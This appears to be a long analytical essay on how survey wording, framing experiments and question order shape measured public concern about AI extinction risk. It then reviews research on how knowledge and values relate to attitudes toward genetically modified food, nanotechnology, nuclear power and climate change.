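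The answer format also changed the ratio between the graduates' estimates less than it changed the estimates themselves. Their median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. A survey that asks about several risks in the same format can therefore give some evidence of how people compare those risks, even if every estimate is far too high or too low.

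Differences between groups are less reliable on extinction questions than analysts usually assume. Differences by age and by party both reversed from one extinction question to another, so a claim that one group fears extinction more than another needs support from several kinds of question.

Repeating the same question is the best way to detect change. Between 2022 and 2023, when AI was constantly in the news, the AI researchers' mean answers barely changed. They went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the first extinction question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the question about control.

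Public concern about extinction fell and then partly recovered. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, in a poll of 1,989 adults. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, and was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). The ten-point fall is well outside sampling error, but the six-point rise is only just outside it, because each of the later polls had a margin of about four points. General concern about AI stayed almost level in Pew's surveys over the same period, so fear of extinction can change without much change in how the public feels about AI as a whole.

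Quinnipiac's 73% can't be added to that series because the polls used different questions and sampling methods. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, while YouGov asks about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also telephones randomly chosen numbers, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Concern may well have risen since June 2025, but we can't tell by how much from a 30-point gap between such different polls. On a question that Quinnipiac did repeat, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September.

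## Experiments on framing and question order

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of presentation, unlike comparisons between different pollsters' results. Several teams have run such experiments with texts about AI since 2020, but hardly anyone has randomised question order to measure its effect.

A news story can affect opinion in three ways that people often confuse. After a report that a terrorist used AI to design a weapon, for example, readers might think of weapons instead of their jobs when they next hear "AI", they might become more worried about AI overall, or they might want a new law. Readers can swap one worry for another without becoming more worried overall, and even those who become much more worried may not believe that a law would help.

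### Which risk comes to mind

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about extinction risks, asked 350 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. About 12% named AI. Each participant then read or watched one of seven news items about the dangers of AI (50 people per item) and answered again. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% gave AI a more prominent place in their answers than before.

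News can therefore put AI on people's list of threats, at least for a few minutes. But every participant saw a warning about AI, so there was no control group. Some may have changed their answers because they guessed the survey's purpose.

Definitions can also change how people think of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 250 people rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions of AI and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. One of the two most effective also described it as lacking awareness or consciousness. Afterwards, people agreed more that AI looks for patterns and thought of it less as sentient, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But the definitions nearly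 gave away the answers, and there was no control group that rated the statements without reading a definition.

The institute's main experiments did have control groups. Between July 2022 and March 2023 it tested 32 short messages on 7,867 adults from opt-in panels. Explaining how people design, train and monitor AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4% in one version and 6% in another. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5% when the message described AI as an echo of powerful people's interests, but by less than 2% when it described AI as an echo of society's biases and didn't mention power.

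Some of these effects may be due to chance. The 32 messages and five sets of questions allowed 160 comparisons, about eight of which would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no message worked. The fieldwork also ended within four months of ChatGPT's release, so the same definitions might have less effect today, when many people have their own experience of AI.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

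In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Such critics fear that talk of extinction makes people less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. All participants in the February and June 2024 experiments were American, and half of those in the May experiment were British.

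Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

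The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the increase was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

If headlines about extinction made people worry less about other harms, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

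| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment (2024) | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
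| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance. June's experiment was larger, and its result for impact is precise enough to count against a fall of that size. Before correction its p-value was 0.45, which corresponds to an effect 0.76 times its standard error. So

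standard error = 0.11 / 0.76 = 0.145

margin = 1.96 × 0.145 = 0.28

and the true change in June probably lay between −0.17 and +0.39. A slight distraction effect remains possible. The May and June results also differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because of the British participants or because people rated one statement per category in May and all of them in June.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. Even participants who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as more likely. But the critics are also worried about newspaper space, research money and politicians' time, which are limited. A legislator could rate both kinds of risk as serious and still hold hearings on only one. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to study how legislators and editors spend their time.

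### How much a text changes overall concern

The length of the text seems to matter a lot. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults from a probability-based panel in March 2020. One group read a single sentence saying that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", and another read a single sentence saying that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

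Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. On a combined scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the two sentences was statistically significant. Although the frightening sentence mentioned the end of humanity, that difference was small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

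Pictures of film villains, household robots or virtual assistants did not clearly change support by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with pictures of the killer machines from *Terminator* and *Avengers*. These were the highest and lowest of 16 groups, so chance probably exaggerates the gap.

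For an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and all but a control group also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article promised better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching, and the other described dangers in the same areas. The table shows the changes compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

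| Question | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Whether scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

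The alarming article had the larger effect on every question. (The published text gives identical figures for the second and third questions, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The comparison with the control group is weaker than it looks. The control group had 1,330 people, but the article groups had only 829 and 877, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This check didn't apply to the control group. If the three groups started out equal, more than a third of each article group is missing, and people who skip articles about AI may think differently about it from people who read them. Comparing the two articles with each other largely avoids this problem. Readers of the two articles ended up 1.2 points apart on overall impact.

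Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects readers' views when the content stays the same. Between January and May 2026, participants from Prolific read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, written in one of two styles. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The four groups had 718 participants in total after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

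The researchers compared 13 outcomes using Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like language makes no difference for 12 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Small effects could still build up over years of reading about machines that "think", and a single session can't capture that buildup.

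A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risks. Their view of AI's impact on society became more negative, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. That ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so even a modest change can produce a huge ratio. These readers also expressed less confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers. The evidence was inconclusive about whether readers changed their views on humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to the articles.

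Surveys without random assignment often report larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% among people at a Harvard talk and two-sided discussion. Those who already knew the subject well changed less. But this audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and half had started with an estimate of 50% or more, so the result is weak evidence of how the public would respond.

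People who answer the same question before and after reading a text may also try to be consistent or to give the answer the researchers seem to want. A 2021 analysis largely dismissed this concern, but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that the analysis rested on six experiments with convenience samples. A control group that answers twice but reads something unrelated would show how much of the change comes from repeating the question.

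### Support for policies moves less

In the *Science Communication* experiment, the alarming article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points but raised the importance participants gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The hopeful article barely changed opinion on regulation. People who expect great things from AI may also want rules, and many participants may already have rated regulation near the top of the scale. Either way, a campaign could make people much more pessimistic about AI and win few new supporters for regulation.

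The question also named no law, so even the 0.21 is of little use to a legislator. FrameWorks asked about specific policies, including independent audits and a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, but the effects it presents in support of its recommendations are all on beliefs about bias or human involvement, not on support for those policies. It writes for researchers and advocates, who would surely have wanted to see a convincing effect on policy support if there was one.

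### What the 2025 message test measured

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent chose the most and least compelling of four messages, and did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

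In a study by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. They conclude that campaigners who want the public to demand limits on AI should talk about jobs and children. Their abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in their results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

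This method measures how persuasive people find a message compared with the others on the screen, not what they believe. A respondent who is sure that AI will cause extinction can still find a sentence about children more moving, and one who thinks AI will create jobs can recognise a good argument about unemployment. The scores are also relative, so they rank the six themes without showing whether any of them is persuasive.

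No one in the test signed a petition either, and a change in attitudes may not lead to a change in behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which effects on the two were uncorrelated. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so concern about jobs may not lead to political action.

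The study also tested only three messages per theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people picked the theme as best about as often as worst. Extinction might also have scored higher with better-written messages. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, so bad writing alone probably doesn't explain the low score.

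### How long the effects last

These AI experiments measured opinions soon after people read the text, and none shows whether the effect lasted a month. Experiments on other subjects suggest that much of it would be gone by then. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told Americans where the parties stood on five policies and asked for their opinions. When they asked again three days later, about half of the effect remained. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, which reports experiments on partisan media, the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week.

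Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for much longer. Participants had text conversations, typically 14 minutes long, in which an AI system or a person tried to change their minds about British policies. Among the 2,782 who answered again, typically ten months later, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

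About a seventh of the AI's effect survived. If it had halved every three days, as the effect in Tappin and Hewitt's study did over the first three days, only a seventh would have been left after about eight days. Persuasion may fade quickly at first and then slowly, or the effect of a long conversation may last longer than that of a party label. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, proposed a reason for the second possibility: the effect of new information should last, while the effect of a frame that only brings a familiar thought to mind should fade fast.

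The AI conversations contained an average of 37 checkable claims, so by Coppock's reasoning their effects should have lasted unusually well, but most of the effect still faded. The effect of five headlines about extinction would probably fade at least as much. If the alarming article's 0.67-point effect on support for developing AI shrank in the same proportion, about 0.1 points would remain after ten months. A poll taken just after a widely reported warning could therefore record concern that would fade within a few months unless new warnings renewed it.

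Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. The review *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) found that most studies report effects beyond the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people encounter competing frames. There is little evidence on this for AI. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, average support was 2.55 among people who read both sentences and 2.50 among those who read neither. The margin of error for that difference is about 0.11, so the two sentences together had little or no effect. But neither sentence had a significant effect by itself, so this result can't show that one cancelled the other.

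A better test would give one group the alarming article, a second the hopeful one, a third both, and a fourth an unrelated article, then question everyone again after a month. It would show whether the alarming article's effect lasts longer than the hopeful one's, which matters because the alarming article had the larger immediate effect.

### Question order is almost untested

Randomised tests of question order are very rare in surveys on AI. FrameWorks shuffled its questions to prevent order effects, and Hoes and Gilardi shuffled their statements in June, but neither reports whether the order changed the answers. Hou and colleagues kept some questions in a fixed order and list this as a limitation. Polls in which order may have mattered a great deal, such as Bold Decision's on SB 1047, used the same order for everyone.

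Shuffling the questions keeps any one order from skewing the average, but earlier questions still influence each person's answers. Researchers can test for this influence with the data they already have, by comparing people who saw the question on extinction first with people who saw it last.

Until someone does, the best guide is research on other subjects. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines experiments on choices such as whether to take money now or later. According to query theory, people think of reasons one after another and give more weight to those they consider first. Changing the order in which people considered reasons reduced the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. So order can matter, but changing the order of people's thoughts about one choice is a more direct intervention than moving a question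 in a survey.

Experiments on AI framing give a rough idea of how an earlier question might affect later answers. A question that mentions extinction is more like Bingaman and colleagues' one-sentence warning than like a 400-word article, and that warning lowered support by only 0.09 points on a five-point scale compared with no frame. Most single questions about AI probably have little effect on the next answer, though a series of worrying questions could have a larger effect.

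The older experiments on communist reporters and young drivers suggest two exceptions. People who have just said that drug companies must test their products before selling them may find it hard to exempt AI companies, just as Americans who wanted access for their own reporters found it hard to refuse it to Russian reporters. And people who have just complained about deepfakes may leave them out when a pollster asks about AI in general, and so would report less concern.

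Testing this would be cheap. To measure an order effect to within five percentage points when opinion is evenly split, a pollster needs about 768 people for each order:

1.96 × √(0.25/768 + 0.25/768) = 0.05

Comparing two halves of a sample with a margin of error of about 5 points takes 1,536 people in all. Pew and Gallup each surveyed more than 3,000 for their 2026 polls on AI, and Quinnipiac's March sample of 1,397 would have given a margin of about 5.2 points. Quinnipiac could have asked half of its respondents whether AI would do more good or harm in daily life before asking how concerned they were. This would have tested whether the earlier questions in its poll helped produce the 55% who expected more harm.

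## Knowledge and concern about nuclear power, modified food, nanotechnology and climate

The texts in these experiments took only minutes to read, so the results are weak evidence of what people would think if they understood a technology well. Scientists and politicians have often assumed that better-informed people would worry less. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested this assumption with surveys about older technologies, mostly by giving people a short science quiz and comparing the opinions of high and low scorers.

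The assumption that people worry about a technology mainly because they lack knowledge of it is usually called the deficit model. It sounds plausible for genetically modified food, which comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a survey in which 88% of scientists were open to genetically modified organisms, compared with 37% of American adults. In other surveys, only 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and 20% of Europeans thought that eating modified food might change their own genes, a fear that a biology lesson should remove.

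But knowledge could also raise concern, because people don't worry about a danger they have never heard of. Or it could divide people, as in knowledge polarization, where well-informed members of groups with different values disagree more than poorly informed members do.

### Three predictions in one equation

A single regression equation can express all three possibilities:

concern = a + b × K + c × V + d × K × V

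K is a person's knowledge and V is their values, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose a positive V means that someone distrusts regulation and a negative V means that they distrust business. One more standard deviation of knowledge then goes with a change in concern of b + d × V.

If the deficit model is right, b is negative and d is zero, so better-informed people worry less whatever their values. If knowledge raises concern, b is positive. Under knowledge polarization, d has the same sign as c, so the gap between the two sides grows with knowledge, and b can be positive, negative or zero.

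Take a scale from 0 to 10, with a = 5, b = 0, c = −1 and d = −0.5.

| | Low knowledge (K = −1) | High knowledge (K = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts business (V = −1) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Distrusts regulation (V = +1) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average, if the groups are equal in size | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A pollster who looked only at the averages would conclude that knowledge made no difference, although the gap between people who distrust business and those who don't is three times as large among the well informed. The averages also depend on how many people distrust business. If 70% of a country does, average concern is 5.2 among the poorly informed and 5.6 among the well informed. If only 30% does, the figures are 4.8 and 4.4. Surveys in two countries could therefore find opposite effects of knowledge, even though people with the same values and knowledge gave the same answers in both.

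For climate change, the deficit model predicts that b is positive. Scientists consider the danger serious, so people who know more science should be more worried.

### Small correlations in 40 countries

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included quizzes with true-or-false statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves". For each survey, the paper estimated how well a person's quiz score predicted a favourable attitude, after adjusting for age, gender and education.

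The average of their 499 estimates was 0.08. A person one standard deviation above average on knowledge was thus 0.08 standard deviations more favourable, which means that knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude. The link depended on what the quiz and the attitude questions were about. The coefficients of their full model give these estimates:

| Quiz | Attitude | Link |
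|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Science's role in solving environmental problems | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Modified food | 0.07 |

Accepting modified food is weakly related to knowing some genetics and almost unrelated to knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms. Allum and colleagues describe the link between biology knowledge and attitudes to biotechnology as about as strong as the 0.14 for science in general. That seems to leave out the model's coefficient for the lower baseline in biology quizzes. With it included, the link is about half as strong.

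The deficit model is therefore right about the direction of the link between knowledge and most of these attitudes, but knowledge explains far too little to be the main reason for public worry. Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the estimates.

The regressions had no terms for values, so an overall link near zero could hide opposite links in two groups. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study that gave some sign of this. In that study, well-informed people were more likely to hold very positive attitudes to agricultural biotechnology and also more likely to hold very negative ones.

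### Climate change and nuclear power

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) included values and the product term. In January 2010, 1,540 American adults from a representative panel rated the risks of climate change and nuclear power from 0 to 10. They also answered eight science questions and 14 mathematical problems, and the researchers combined the results into one score.

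Another twelve questions measured respondents' values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less inequality and more collective responsibility. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to play down environmental risks, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on industry.

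Across the whole sample, people with higher scores were very slightly less concerned about climate change. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that people who were less concerned answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for those who were more concerned. Converted back to the 0–10 scale, the regression predicts the following ratings for people one standard deviation from average on knowledge and on both scales of values. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

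| Risk | Knowledge | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Low | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Climate change | High | 8.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | Low | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power | High | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

On climate change, the two groups were further apart among people with high scores, as knowledge polarization predicts. But more than four-fifths of that gap was already present among people with low scores, and the two product terms were only just significant as a pair (p ≈ 0.045). Values mattered a great deal for opinions on climate change, and knowledge widened the division a little.

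On nuclear power, the gap between the two groups grew by about 70%. Yet people who knew more were less worried in both groups, by about one point among egalitarian communitarians and two among hierarchical individualists. These results are evidence for both the deficit model and polarization, because b and d were both negative.

Kahan and colleagues explain the divisions by what people stand to gain from their beliefs. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can affect how colleagues treat them. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may lose friends, and so may a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. It makes sense for each of them to believe what their friends believe, and people who are good at handling evidence may be better at finding reasons for those beliefs.

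### Does the quiz measure knowledge?

Most of the 22 questions were mathematical puzzles. Only one, on whether all radioactivity is man-made, related to nuclear power, and none was about climate change. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat cost a dollar more than the ball, and respondents had to work out the price of the ball. Only 12% gave the right answer, five cents. The score therefore measured reasoning ability and schooling at least as much as knowledge, and people with high scores may also differ from others in income, work and reading habits. The result doesn't show how opinions would change if a government taught everyone climate science.

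Kahan and other researchers later tested the role of ability directly in an experiment on "motivated numeracy". They gave people a table of invented results. Some participants read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others read that they showed the effect of gun bans on crime. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream table more accurately. With the gun table, their advantage was greatest when the correct answer suited their politics. But attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results, so the explanation that people use their ability to defend their own side is less certain than the survey pattern.

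A duller explanation could account for some of the pattern on climate change. People who know little about an issue are more likely to have non-attitudes, and made-up answers have little to do with a person's values. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which well-informed people gave more consistent answers about science. Suppose 17% of people with low scores in each group picked a number with no regard to their values, and everyone else was as divided as people with high scores. The random answers would have the same average in both groups, so they would shrink the gap by 17%:

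5.6 × (1 − 0.17) = 4.7

which is the gap among people with low scores. On this account, knowledge wouldn't push people apart. It would only make it more likely that they had an opinion to report. Random answers explain the nuclear results less well, because they would have to come from about 42% of people with low scores.

### An experiment on nanotechnology

A randomised experiment can test whether information itself divides people. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, suited such an experiment in 2006 because few people had an opinion on it. Polls had found that people who knew something about nanotechnology were unusually favourable towards it. Some analysts concluded that support would grow as awareness spread, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the "familiarity hypothesis".

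*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this on about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. Everyone read a short neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as lighter materials and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Participants then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers more favourable to nanotechnology.

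| | Description only | Benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average stayed flat while the two groups moved apart, much as in the numerical example. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of quiz scores, but the effect is small. The final gap was a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and the 350 people who read the paragraphs fell into four groups by their values, averaging fewer than 90 people each. The study also used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction.

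The study gave a convincing reason to doubt the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who had read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can't have changed their views on those subjects. Men, educated people and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, and they may worry less about most things.

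A gap between group averages also doesn't mean most people move to the extremes. *Contested science* reports a study that measured people's beliefs before and after they saw evidence. On nanotechnology, only about 9% became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, compared with 12% on climate change. Almost all of the 9% had started out as strong believers in nanotechnology's benefits.

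### Which issues divide educated people

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, compared six issues using the 2006 and 2010 General Social Surveys, part of a long-running national survey of Americans. They used three measures of knowledge: general education, whether people had taken science courses at both school and college, and an 11-point science quiz. For each measure, they tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among more knowledgeable people. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results significant at the 1% level.

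| Issue | Wider gap with more education? | With science courses? | With a higher quiz score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No |
| Modified food | No | No | No |

Ten of the 18 tests found a wider gap. Chance alone would rarely produce even one. The gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists followed a similar pattern on stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution. The climate result is less reliable than the others because it is based on only 141 people.

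On nanotechnology and modified food, liberals and conservatives gave similar answers whatever their level of education, and the deficit model, which holds that people who know more science have views closer to the evidence, fits better. Each additional correct answer on the quiz was associated with 15% higher odds of holding a view of nanotechnology that matched the scientific evidence. It was also associated with about 10% higher odds of being willing to eat modified food, although that association was not statistically significant at the 1% level.

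For two issues, Drummond and Fischhoff could also test knowledge of the subject itself, using questions about nanotechnology and, for climate change, the polar regions. The political gap was no wider among people who scored higher on either set of questions. If this held up in a larger sample, it would suggest that polarization increases with general schooling but not with knowledge about the climate.

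Some of the questions also make it hard to tell knowledge from belief. A respondent who rejects evolution may know exactly what biologists say about it but have no way to show this in the survey. So a wider gap among educated people on such a question doesn't mean that half of them are ignorant of the science.

Education can make people more accurate overall while also polarizing them, if it brings most people closer to the scientific consensus but moves one side much further than the other. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites studies in which highly educated people were less likely than others to reject the consensus on climate change, even though political ideology predicted their views more strongly than it predicted other people's.

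### Thinking you know

Many polls ask people how much they have heard about a subject or how well they understand it, because that is quicker than a quiz. Self-assessed and tested knowledge can be related to people's views in opposite ways. Fernbach, Light and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, reported in 2019 that stronger opponents of modified food knew less about science and genetics but thought they understood modified food better.

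*Consumer Understanding, Extremity, and Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods* (2018), an earlier poster on the research, describes a survey of 501 American adults. Participants rated their opposition to modified food and their concern about it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and answered 15 true-or-false questions. Among most people, those who scored higher on the questions also rated their understanding higher, but among the strongest opponents, those who rated their understanding highest tended to score lowest. According to a summary from the University of Colorado Boulder, samples in the United States, France and Germany gave similar results, as did a study of gene therapy, the medical use of genetic engineering. Attitudes to climate change did not show the pattern.

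People who scored lower on the quiz were more opposed, as the deficit model would predict. But the self-ratings cast doubt on the usual remedy of educating them. Fernbach and colleagues argue that people who believe they already understand modified food are unlikely to learn much from an education campaign, and that communicators should first help them see the limits of their knowledge. That is a reasonable guess, but the surveys didn't test it because they included no teaching.

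In a random sample of British adults, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetic science were both more likely than people with moderate views to believe they understood it well, but only the strongest supporters were right.

Studies disagree about how self-assessed knowledge relates to views of genetically modified food. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that people who overestimated what they knew saw more risk and less benefit in it. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to consider it safe. The studies may disagree because confidence is high at both ends of the range of opinion.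 A straight line through the data would then slope up or down depending on whether the sample contained more confident supporters or more confident opponents. A poll that reports only the views of people who have "heard a lot" about a technology has the same problem, and it doesn't separate the well informed from those who only feel informed.

### Teaching people the science

Experiments can show whether teaching people about a technology changes their attitudes to it. In a study published in 2019, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students the science of modified food over several weeks. The students became more favourable towards it, more willing to eat it and less likely to see it as risky. This is the best support for the deficit model on any of these technologies. The lessons covered the technology itself, and Allum and colleagues had also found that this kind of knowledge matters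 more than knowledge of general science. But students who take weeks of lessons aren't typical of the public, and few of them are likely to have been committed opponents.

In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) told psychology students how far scientists agree. Students who read that scientists largely agreed that humans are changing the climate, or that modified food is safe, thought the consensus was stronger, which in turn made them more likely to agree with it. The effect appeared for both issues, although only climate change had become a major dispute between political parties.

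The nanotechnology experiment produced a different result partly because it gave people different information. Its two paragraphs listed possible benefits and risks without saying which were larger, so readers had to weigh them and could use their values to do so. A lesson on how a technology works, or a statement that scientists agree, gives people less opportunity to do this. "More information" is therefore too vague a description of a policy, because a leaflet with balanced arguments and a biology course could change opinion in different ways, even on the same technology.

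### Why the technologies differ

Drummond and Fischhoff suggest three reasons why education might be associated with wider gaps. Educated people may be better at defending what they already believe, may gain confidence faster than knowledge, or may be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. The first two reasons should apply to every technology, so they don't easily explain why modified food and nanotechnology are exceptions. The third explains them more easily, because in 2006 and 2010 the American parties had not taken clear sides on either, and religious groups that had a position on nanotechnology had barely publicised that position.

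The 2010 survey by Kahan and colleagues fits this explanation. On climate change, the groups were nearly five points apart even among people with low scores, as one would expect if almost everyone had learned where their side stood. On nuclear power, the gap was small among people with low scores and much larger among people with high scores, perhaps because only those who followed public affairs knew that the issue divided left and right. If so, knowledge polarization would be absent before the parties take sides, strongest while an issue is becoming political, and weaker once everyone knows which side is theirs. Two issues in one survey can't establish this sequence, and random answers from people with low scores could have produced some of the same pattern. Testing it would require following a single issue for years, starting before the parties took positions.

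The nanotechnology experiment is the main evidence against this explanation, because Kahan and colleagues found a division when hardly anyone could have known a party line. Values may be enough to divide people once they have to weigh benefits against risks. But the effect was small, and four years later Drummond and Fischhoff's data still showed no political gap on nanotechnology among educated people. Outside an experiment, few people read two balanced paragraphs about a new material, so values may not divide them until politicians or journalists start an argument about it.

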